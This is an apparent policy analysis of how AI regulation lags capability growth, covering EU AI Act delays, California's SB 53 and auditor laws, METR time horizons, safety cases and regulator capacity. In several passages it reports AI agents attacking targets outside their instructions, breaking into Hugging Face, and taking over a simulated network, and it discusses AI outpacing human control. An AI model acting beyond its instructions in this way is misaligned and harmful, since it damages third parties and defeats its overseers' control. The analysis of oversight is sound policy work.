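The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. California's frontier AI law took effect about a year after the bill was introduced. AI changed a great deal in both periods, but it is hard to say how much of that change the laws needed to account for. The EU's law would probably have been worse if legislators had finished it sooner.

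### Why rules tend to arrive late

In 1980 David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course, but they can't predict its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is often "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, calls this a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the loss of control partly to groups that grow up around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

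The dilemma is worse for AI models whose weights are published, because anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall them all. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, even after years of use. Pre-deployment testing eases the dilemma in both cases, because the developer learns something about a model's effects while the model is still easy to change.

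*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) uses the term "pacing problem" for the failure of law and ethics to keep up with science and technology. Marchant's evidence includes the exponential growth of computing power and biological knowledge, and he argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have meanwhile become slower. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied certain requirements in a clean-air statute to the existing ozone standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Congress should therefore have seen that the requirements would stop making sense.

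A faster legislature would reduce the pacing problem but could worsen the Collingridge dilemma, because it would decide earlier and with less knowledge.

### Four delays in the EU AI Act

The lag is easier to measure as four separate delays: the time it takes to notice a risk, agree on a rule, bring the rule into force, and begin enforcing it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but, as Cooley (2026) explains, its obligations start on staggered dates. The third delay therefore runs until companies actually have to comply. For general-purpose models, the delays were:

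| Delay | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the risk | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 19 |
| Agreeing on a rule | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Act enters into force, August 2024 | 20 |
| Bringing the rule into force | Act enters into force, August 2024 | Duties apply to new models, August 2025 | 12 |
| Beginning enforcement | Duties apply, August 2025 | Commission gains its powers, August 2026 | 12 |
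| Total | | | 63 |

The figure for noticing is the least certain. The 2021 proposal mostly regulated AI by its use, in areas such as recruitment and policing, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT made the omission obvious to the public, but OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and EU governments were already discussing general-purpose AI by late 2021. Measuring from GPT-3's release would give a longer delay, and measuring from the first official discussion would give a shorter one.

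Voluntary testing can probably do most to shorten this delay. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI found that the model would attack targets outside its instructions, and it needed only OpenAI's consent to run the test. But finding a risk early doesn't help much if the other three delays are long.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Act's duties had applied to new models for eleven months, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. By early December it could enforce them but had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime. The 12 months in the table are a minimum because they run only until the Commission could act, not until it first orders a company to change something.

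The timetable for high-risk systems is different. The original proposal already covered them, so the delay in noticing had ended by April 2021, but legislators took another 39 months to bring the Act into force. Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were supposed to comply 24 months after that, in August 2026. The EU then moved the date to 2 December 2027, 40 months after the Act came into force. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028, seven years after the proposal.

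The postponement left much of the Act unchanged. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the general date of application remained 2 August 2026, and National Law Review (2026) warned companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause.

### Waiting for technical standards

The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on European standards bodies to work out how a company can show that its system does so. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, a firm selling recruitment software has to choose its own tests and hope that the regulator accepts them.

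The Commission had asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the standards bodies were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as a reason for the postponement, because companies should have standards, common specifications and guidelines before the requirements apply. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, says the EU also wanted national authorities to be fully established before enforcement began.

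The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have tied the new dates to the standards. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were available, and systems inside products after twelve months. The deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 would have applied only if the standards took too long. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the final law made them the starting dates.

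This gives companies a date they can plan for, but it removes the chance of an earlier start. If the Commission confirmed the standards in January 2027, the original proposal would have required recruitment software to comply that July. The final law gives the software's makers until December, so job applicants would wait five months longer for protection, even though the reason for the delay would be gone.

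The amendment itself took effect only six days before the original deadline. EU governments adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) describes as "the very last minute". Until it took effect, careful companies had to prepare for duties that legislators were about to postpone, while others could save money by waiting.

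Late standards account for at most 16 of the 40 months, because legislators always intended to give companies two years to prepare. Some rules don't need standards, because telling a company that it may not sell a certain product is much easier than defining how accurate a recruitment system has to be. The same amendment banned AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to FEDIL, the grace period for this ban ended on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the amendment took effect.

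The rules for general-purpose models also depended on a late document, the Code of Practice. The Act called for it by May 2025, but the Commission published it in July, about three weeks before the duties began. Legislators kept to the August date anyway. Enforcement would not start until a year after the duties did, which gave companies some time to adapt, and a code drafted by thirteen experts was probably easier to finish than standards that many national bodies had to agree on.

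### Was California faster, or did it start later?

EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies made the voluntary Seoul commitments. The companies' safety frameworks were due at the Paris summit less than nine months later, half a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, but only about half of the companies had a finished framework roughly on time.

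| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal start | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | Proposal, April 2021 |
| Final agreement | May 2024 | September 2025 | May 2024 |
| Promise due or duties apply | February 2025 | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| Enforcement possible | Never | January 2026 | August 2026 |
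| Months from ChatGPT to promise or duties | 26 | 37 | 32 |
| Months from ChatGPT to possible enforcement | No end date | 37 | 44 |

SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, and its duties and penalties both began about three months later. But the EU's duties began five months before California's, so the EU had the shorter lag after the release of ChatGPT. California moved quickly once it had a bill that the governor would sign. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California took nearly two years.

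California also had less to agree on. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow documents that several of them had already written. The AI Act covers uses of AI from policing to medical equipment in 27 countries, so a fair comparison of speed would have to account for how much each law regulates. California did have one clear advantage over the EU, because it could enforce its law from the first day.

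### How much can AI change in 24 months?

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how different the models are by the time a rule takes effect, which calendar time doesn't show. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays experts to do each task, records how long they take, and runs an AI agent on the same task six times. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

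*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic estimated a doubling time of about four months, though UK AISI's estimate was for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The Commission's enforcement powers began 24 months after the AI Act entered into force. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles six times in that period and grows 64-fold. With a doubling time of seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and grows about 11-fold. A one-hour horizon would therefore grow to 64 hours, or eight working days, on the faster trend and to about 11 hours on the slower one.

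By the same formula, in the nearly nine months that companies had to write their frameworks after Seoul, the horizon would grow about fivefold on the faster trend and two and a half times on the slower one. In the three months between the signing of SB 53 and its first day in force, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 or 1.3. The horizon therefore grows far more during long delays than short ones, and the estimate becomes much more sensitive to the assumed rate. After two years, a three-month difference in the doubling time changes the result almost sixfold.

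#### Why 64-fold growth is not 64 times the risk

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and does not directly measure harm. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Results on them are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The danger also depends on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work and how well prepared the targets are.

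Risk can also grow in jumps. A model that fails on the last of 32 steps in a network attack hasn't taken over the network, so the improvement that gets it through that step may matter more than a much larger improvement earlier. A success rate of 50% would be too low for a hospital to rely on, but it might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

The highest values are unreliable even as measures of ability. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a warning that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The likely reason is a shortage of long tasks, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set take a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, its estimate depends on its results on the few long ones. The 64-hour figure in the example above would be four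 times METR's limit.

METR is also uncertain how long humans need for its tasks. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 30% reduction would change a measured lag by only about two months, and a 60% reduction by a little over five.

Differences between kinds of work matter more. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found broadly similar exponential trends across the domains it studied, so these gaps can be converted into time. At the two doubling times used here, the gap between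 visual computer use and software equals between 21 months and almost four years of progress. A law on automated hacking could therefore be badly out of date while a law on household robots is still premature.

### How thresholds and definitions age

A rule can also become outdated after it takes effect. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes four problems that new technology causes for law. The technology may need a special rule, leave people unsure how an existing rule applies, make a rule cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for a rule. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing is an example of the second problem. The Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations of training computation, could end up covering both too much and too little.

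The Act's computing threshold may come to cover too many models. Very few exceeded it when legislators settled on it in 2023, but as computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the frontier can afford to train models above it, and the Act will then presume that those models pose systemic risk.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations may cover too little because developers learn to get more ability from the same computation. If better methods halved the training computation needed for a certain level of ability every year, a model that needed 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would need 10^25 in 2026 and 5 × 10^24 in 2027. The 2027 version would be just as capable but fall below the threshold. Developers can also give a finished model more computing power when it runs, which adds nothing to the training total. UK AISI found that this can change how capable an agent appears. The Commission can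 designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first. California's threshold of 10^26 will take longer to cover ordinary models but will miss more of the efficient ones.

Voluntary texts become outdated in the same ways. Many of the White House commitments of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then available, so at first they covered no model that the public could use. They soon covered almost every new frontier model. By 2026 they probably also covered many small, cheap models that nobody would consider a frontier risk, although the text gives no way to measure a model's "overall" power.

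The Seoul commitments avoid this problem by covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time. But this relative definition lets models drop out of scope as the frontier advances. A model that just met the definition in May 2024 would be far behind the frontier today, though no less dangerous. A developer that stays a few months behind the leaders could argue that it was never covered, even if its latest model is more capable than anything that worried governments at Seoul. UK AISI's tests of open-weight models on cyber tasks show that this could happen.

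Tests can go out of date even faster than thresholds. If an agreement had required developers to report whether their models could take over Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network, the answer would soon have been "yes" for every leading model.

A company can revise its own safety framework much faster than a parliament can amend a law, but its revisions can also weaken the framework, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Agreements between many companies are harder to revise. Nobody has the job of updating the White House commitments, and later summits have mostly produced new promises rather than correcting old ones.

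### Does the law need to catch up?

Bennett Moses is sceptical of the idea of a race between law and technology. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she complained that people who say law can't "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would mean. Most inventions don't require new law, because existing law already applies to all conduct. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. In *Recurring Dilemmas* she adds the example of the electric can opener, which saves time but requires no change in the law.

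This is a good objection to the table of months since ChatGPT, which treats the period before the first AI-specific duty as if no law applied. Fraud, negligence and computer crime laws applied to GPT-6 Astra the day OpenAI released it. The people suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in rely on a computer fraud law that was not written for AI agents.

Bennett Moses has also criticised making technology itself the target of regulation, the subject of a 2013 article listed in UNSW's *Select Publications*. Rules aimed at conduct usually last longer. For example, a ban on breaking into other people's computers applies regardless of how much computation was used to train the AI involved, while a rule for models trained with more than 10^25 operations covers only those above the threshold. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) similarly argues that policymakers should look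 at how AI changes what people do, as well as at individual applications and existing fields of law.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the law "must not chase" technology at all, because forecasts of technology are unreliable and early legislation brings hidden harms, including biased enforcement and capture of the regulator by the companies it oversees. The suspicion that the new rules OpenAI supports might protect it from smaller competitors is an example of the worry about capture.

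General law applies to a new technology immediately, but it has its own lag because people may wait years to find out what it requires. Until a court has ruled on a negligence claim, developers don't know how much testing is enough. This delay may be tolerable for mistakes that a company can pay for and correct, but it is much less tolerable for a biological attack. The first court case would come after the disaster, and no ordinary negligence rule gives officials access to an unreleased model.

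Some delay is also useful. *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues that governments should regulate technologies differently, and probably less, while they are still taking shape. The AI Act partly supports this argument. If legislators had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, Europe would have had a new AI law with no duties designed for the models behind ChatGPT. California also benefited from delay, because by 2025 it could base SB 53 on frameworks that companies had already tried.

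Whether a delay is useful depends on what people learn and what harm happens during it. The EU's long negotiations let legislators respond to a technology they hadn't planned for. The year between the general-purpose duties taking effect and their enforcement is harder to defend on those grounds, because the Commission could have learned more from developers if it had been able to demand answers. That year did give developers and the AI Office time to prepare.

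Political will explains much of the remaining delay. The EU took 39 months to bring the AI Act into force but only eight to propose and adopt the amendment that postponed part of it. The Biden administration took just over three months to turn some of the White House promises into binding reporting requirements, and Trump revoked them on his first day back in office. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 added about a year to California's lag, but that delay came from a disagreement over what the law should contain, not from slow drafting.

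Governments can also change their minds about wanting a law. UTS (2023) reported that Ed Husic, then the Australian minister responsible for technology policy, said he thought "the era of self-regulation is over". By the end of 2025, Australia had decided to rely mainly on its existing laws instead of creating the mandatory guardrails it had considered. Measuring how late those guardrails are makes little sense, because the government no longer plans to introduce them.

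Faster procedures would help most where people agree on the aim but still have technical work to do, as with Europe's missing standards. They would help less with the FRONTIER Act in Congress, because its sponsors have had a written bill since July 2026 and still disagree over whether it should override stricter state laws.

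## Can rules be designed to keep up with the technology?

Legislators can make a law easier to keep current by fixing its aim in the statute and letting a regulator, the company itself or a licensed private auditor change the details. They can also let companies try products under supervision, or give a law an expiry date. Other fields have tried all five designs, with mixed results. Each design relies on some body to do the updating or checking, and the public bodies that would do this for frontier AI are small.

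### Letting a regulator change the numbers

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk without new legislation, through a delegated act. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a text. The European Parliament and the EU's governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Including drafting time, an update would probably take six months to a year.

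A delegated act is not much faster than ordinary legislation at its quickest, since the EU took only eight months to propose and adopt its 2026 amendment to the AI Act. But a delegated act can't reopen the rest of the law, so there is less to dispute. The Commission has been able to change the threshold this way since August 2024, but in December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 operations. The Commission may have seen little need for a change, because it can also designate individual models below the threshold. California delegated less power, since its Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

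The US Commerce Department did update the numerical limits in its export controls. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on computing power and on how fast they exchange data. Precise limits make it clear how to comply with a rule, but they also make it easier to design around. Nvidia sold Chinese customers modified chips that exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the rule. The department rewrote the limits in October 2023 to cover those chips too. This didn't require a vote in Congress, but Nvidia had about a year to sell the modified chips.

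Delegation also lets a regulator change only the parts of a law that the legislature chose. The Commission can move the threshold, but it can't use that power to add a duty to hire independent evaluators, because that would change what the Act requires of developers.

### Making the company argue that its system is safe

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended that operators be required to show how they control a whole platform's hazards, instead of mainly following detailed rules. Since the 1990s, operators in British waters have had to submit a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. They can't run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety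 case, and they must revise the case when the installation changes significantly.

Hadfield and Clark (2023) distinguish two kinds of rule in *Regulatory Markets*, and a safety case combines them. Performance-based rules set the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. Management-based rules require the company to assess its own risks and plan how to manage them, sometimes with official approval.

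For a frontier model, the developer might have to show that releasing it would not make a serious cyberattack much more likely. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, that safeguards would stop anyone from using those skills, or that the model won't attack anything on its own initiative. Each argument needs different evidence. The last is especially hard to support by testing alone, since ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

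Safety cases adapt well because new evidence can invalidate a developer's argument without anyone amending the law. In the summer of 2026, a developer might have argued that its models could not take over a well-defended network. After GPT-6 Astra took over UK AISI's Zero Energy network, the developer of a comparable model would have needed a different argument, and a safety case regime would have required it to find one before release.

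Britain has had no offshore accident with a comparable death toll since Piper Alpha. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because accidents on that scale are rare and the country also moved offshore safety to a different regulator after the inquiry.

The main danger is that the safety case becomes a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found it full of errors. Its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the people responsible for checking their work missed the mistakes. An AI developer that has already set a launch date would have a similar reason to look only for evidence in favour of launching.

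The EU's Code of Practice already contains part of this design, since signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model and can release the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But the AI Office doesn't have to accept the report before release, so the developer in effect approves its own case.

### A market in private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think neither governments nor developers should write the tests. They first proposed an alternative in 2019, in a paper published as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the outcome it wants, license several private regulators that can achieve it, and require every developer to buy one regulator's services. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because any that missed the government's target would risk losing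 its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect potential profits to attract engineers and investors to build better tests, which they doubt governments can do well.

In their example for frontier models, which concerns biological weapons, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts decides which companies qualify, based on whether a company's work justifies high confidence that a model won't help someone make such a weapon. The experts review the licensed companies often at first, and add specific measurements as the science improves. The tests could then change from month to month without a change to the statute.

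Licensing private regulators works best where the government can observe the outcome. It can count the crashes of self-driving cars and see which regulator's clients crash most. Biological attacks are so rare that years might pass without one whether the company red-teaming the models is strict or careless, so the experts would have to judge the company's methods. That makes it hard to stop competition from lowering standards. Suppose one licensed company takes six weeks to test a model and another takes two. A developer in a hurry will choose the second. Unless the experts can tell whether that company is efficient or careless, the first will have to cut its own tests or lose business.

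Hadfield and Clark acknowledge several of these problems. They warn that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that an industry with only two or three companies can't support a competitive market. They also point out that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. But frontier AI has so few developers that this would do little to reduce the number of organizations a government must supervise. They cite credit rating agencies as one cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their mistakes.

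#### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that create parts of such a market. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require anyone to hire one of these auditors to develop or deploy a model, so it leaves out the part of the proposal that would guarantee them customers. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

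An earlier version of the law gave developers a strong reason to take part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill under which certification would have protected a company from civil liability for harm its AI caused. That protection would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, so the incentive to take part is safer but weaker.

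SB 813 requires the agency to "regularly review" its criteria and revise them as technology develops, though the law sets no interval. Auditors propose their own tests and measurements when they apply, so they needn't wait for the state to write them. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending auditors, for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. A bill introduced in Ohio usefully goes further by letting the state revoke an auditor's licence if its methods become obsolete, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

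From January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to join a state register before they sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. Its independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own work or assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation. The audit report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

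The legislature weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and audited companies, and limits on the other services that auditors can sell those companies. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it.

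Demand for these auditors may have to come from elsewhere. From 2028, auditors could use a Californian designation to win work under the Illinois audit law. Insurers and large customers might also ask for audits. Without such demand, frontier developers might seldom hire the auditors California regulates.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows how private certification can fail under an experienced regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft designs met its requirements. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new flight control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a pilot's command and relied on a reading from only one of two sensors. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

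The FAA had not properly understood the MCAS software. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed this "significant misunderstanding" on limitations in the agency's guidance and certification processes. According to AirInsight, congressional investigators found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

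The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote, attributes the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture. It adds that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification complied with the rules. An AI developer could similarly pass every required test with a model that is dangerous in a way the tests don't cover.

But American commercial aviation became much safer while the FAA was delegating certification work. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to an FAA figure cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Better aircraft, training and air traffic control contributed to this decline, so the figure doesn't show that delegation improved safety, only that aviation can be very safe with delegation.

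An independent auditor would be in a better position than Boeing's staff, who were checking their own employer. Independence would have helped get the missing information to the FAA, but it would not have helped much when the agency misunderstood the software or overruled its own experts. A government that licenses AI auditors could make both of those mistakes.

#### Who should pay the auditor?

Both Californian laws allow the audited company to pay for its own audit, although SB 813 says the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for AI evaluation organisations, propose that a fund select and pay the auditors instead. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. An auditor could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain nothing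 by withholding information.

They worry about the evaluators as well as the funding. There are few qualified evaluators, and many belong to the same professional and social circles as developers' staff, so the two groups may overlook the same risks. A fund can't fix that, but training people from other fields as evaluators might.

Kalkar and colleagues also argue that an evaluation should apply only to the version and use that the auditor examined. This is sensible, since an update can change how a model behaves, but it makes slow audits a serious problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take four months, so an audit of that length could start on the day of one release and finish after the next. Auditors would need to examine a company's development process continuously and run shorter checks on each new version.

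### Trying products under supervision

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on real customers within limits it agrees with a regulator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one of the first in 2016 and accepted 24 of 69 applicants in its first round. A company could get a restricted licence, which might cap its number of customers, and advice from an official assigned to its case.

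The best-known evidence comes from *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), a study by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements. It compared financial technology firms that had entered the British sandbox with similar firms that had not. Entering increased the capital that firms raised by about 15% and their chance of raising any by about half. Investors may have taken acceptance as a sign of quality, or worried less about trouble with the regulator later. But the study did not measure safety, and a product that slowly harmed its customers could still have attracted investors.

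The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines for breaking the Act during the trial, but are still liable for damage they cause. Sandboxes could work well for recruitment software, because officials can watch how it treats a few hundred applicants and improve their guidance before thousands of employers use the software.

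Sandboxes are a poor fit for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. Capping the number of customers limits the harm only if the harm stays with those customers, and Hugging Face was not a participant in OpenAI's evaluation. A sandbox also leaves the rules unchanged for everyone outside it, so a regulator that learns something useful from one still has to update its rules in some other way.

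### Laws that expire

An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces legislators to return to a law. Congress attached one to Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which gave the American government broad access to business records. Congress repeatedly renewed the power for a decade. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. In 2020 the House and Senate couldn't agree on another renewal and the power lapsed.

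The expiry date gave critics an opportunity, but Congress made a major change only after learning something new. An AI law with a sunset clause would therefore also need to produce evidence, such as incident reports and audit findings, in time for each renewal. Because Congress has difficulty agreeing on any AI law, there is a real danger that the law would lapse by accident.

The effect of an expiry date depends largely on what happens if legislators do nothing. Developers who dislike a duty to test benefit from deadlock if the duty is due to expire, but they have a reason to support a new agreement if an exemption is due to expire. The federal draft of June 2026 would have given them that reason by limiting pre-emption to three years, after which the states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted.

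Compulsory reviews don't carry the risk that a law will lapse, but nobody has to act on them. Under the AI Act, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It doesn't have to report on the whole law until August 2029, and then every four years. If METR's time horizon followed its faster trend, it would double twelve times between one report and the next.

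### Which design suits frontier AI?

| Design | Speed of update | Legal certainty | Risk of capture | Staff the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator changes the details | Months to a year | High between updates | Moderate; companies lobby the regulator | Few, with technical skills |
| Safety case | Fast; the company must answer new evidence | Low until the regulator shows what it accepts | Moderate; the company knows more than the reviewer | Many experts |
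| Licensed private regulators | Fast for tests, slower for licensing criteria | Moderate | High if the company chooses and pays | Fewer, but able to recognise a bad audit |
| Sandbox | Fast for participants only | High during the trial | Moderate; officials work closely with companies | Many for each product |
| Expiry or review | Years | Low as the date approaches | Moderate; companies lobby at each renewal | Few |

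A safety case is probably the best fit for the gravest risks, because the developer has to respond when a new ability makes an old argument fail. Its weakness is legal uncertainty, which a regulator could reduce by publishing a list of the kinds of evidence it accepts and updating it often. Licensed auditors could check the evidence, provided someone other than the developer chose them. Simple numerical thresholds would still be useful for deciding which developers have to submit a case.

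A regulator that can reject a safety case could also delay useful products for poor reasons. If it were short of staff, even developers with good evidence would have to wait.

### How much capacity do regulators have?

About 40 people at the EU AI Office work on AI safety. UK AISI, one of the best-funded bodies of its kind, had a budget of about £66 million for 2025–26, but it has no power to make or change rules. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and the June 2026 draft would have given CAISI ten times as much a year.

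A rough calculation suggests that the AI Office's 40 safety staff would be too few to run a safety case regime. Suppose ten developers each release a major model every three months, and a proper review takes ten experts two months. The 40 reviews a year would take 800 person-months. The staff can supply 480 if they do no other work and take no leave, which is enough for 24 reviews. Completing all 40 would take about 67 people. Shorter reviews of minor updates would reduce the staff needed, while investigations like the one into OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents would increase it.

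Private auditors would take over some of this work, but Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own technical experts and a reliable budget for oversight. They describe the FAA's oversight of Boeing as grossly underfunded. Charging the industry is one way to protect a budget. Britain's offshore regulator bills oil companies for the time it spends assessing their safety cases, so its income rises with its workload. Frontier developers could easily afford the same arrangement, though the regulator would have to compete with them for experts.

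## Should AI development be slowed to the speed of oversight?

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. UK AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had given him this warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. If regulators and evaluators can't work fast enough, governments could make developers slow down, or developers could choose to. Supporters call this "pacing".

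### How sure is UK AISI?

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them if nothing changes. They wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They are particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a more capable successor without human involvement and each successor does the same. They think this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

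Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher supervises agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

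These figures measure how much work the companies hand over to AI, not how much faster they progress. An agent may spend a day on an experiment that no researcher would have bothered to run. UK AISI acknowledges that much of the data comes from the developers' own estimates. It adds that shortages of computing power or training data, or the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

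The institute's own tests depend less on the companies. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone once doubled every eight months, but by February was doubling in less than five. METR's November study of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind replied that Anthropic's redactions made the study less rigorous, or that the company's fast-growing spending on computing might explain the gain.

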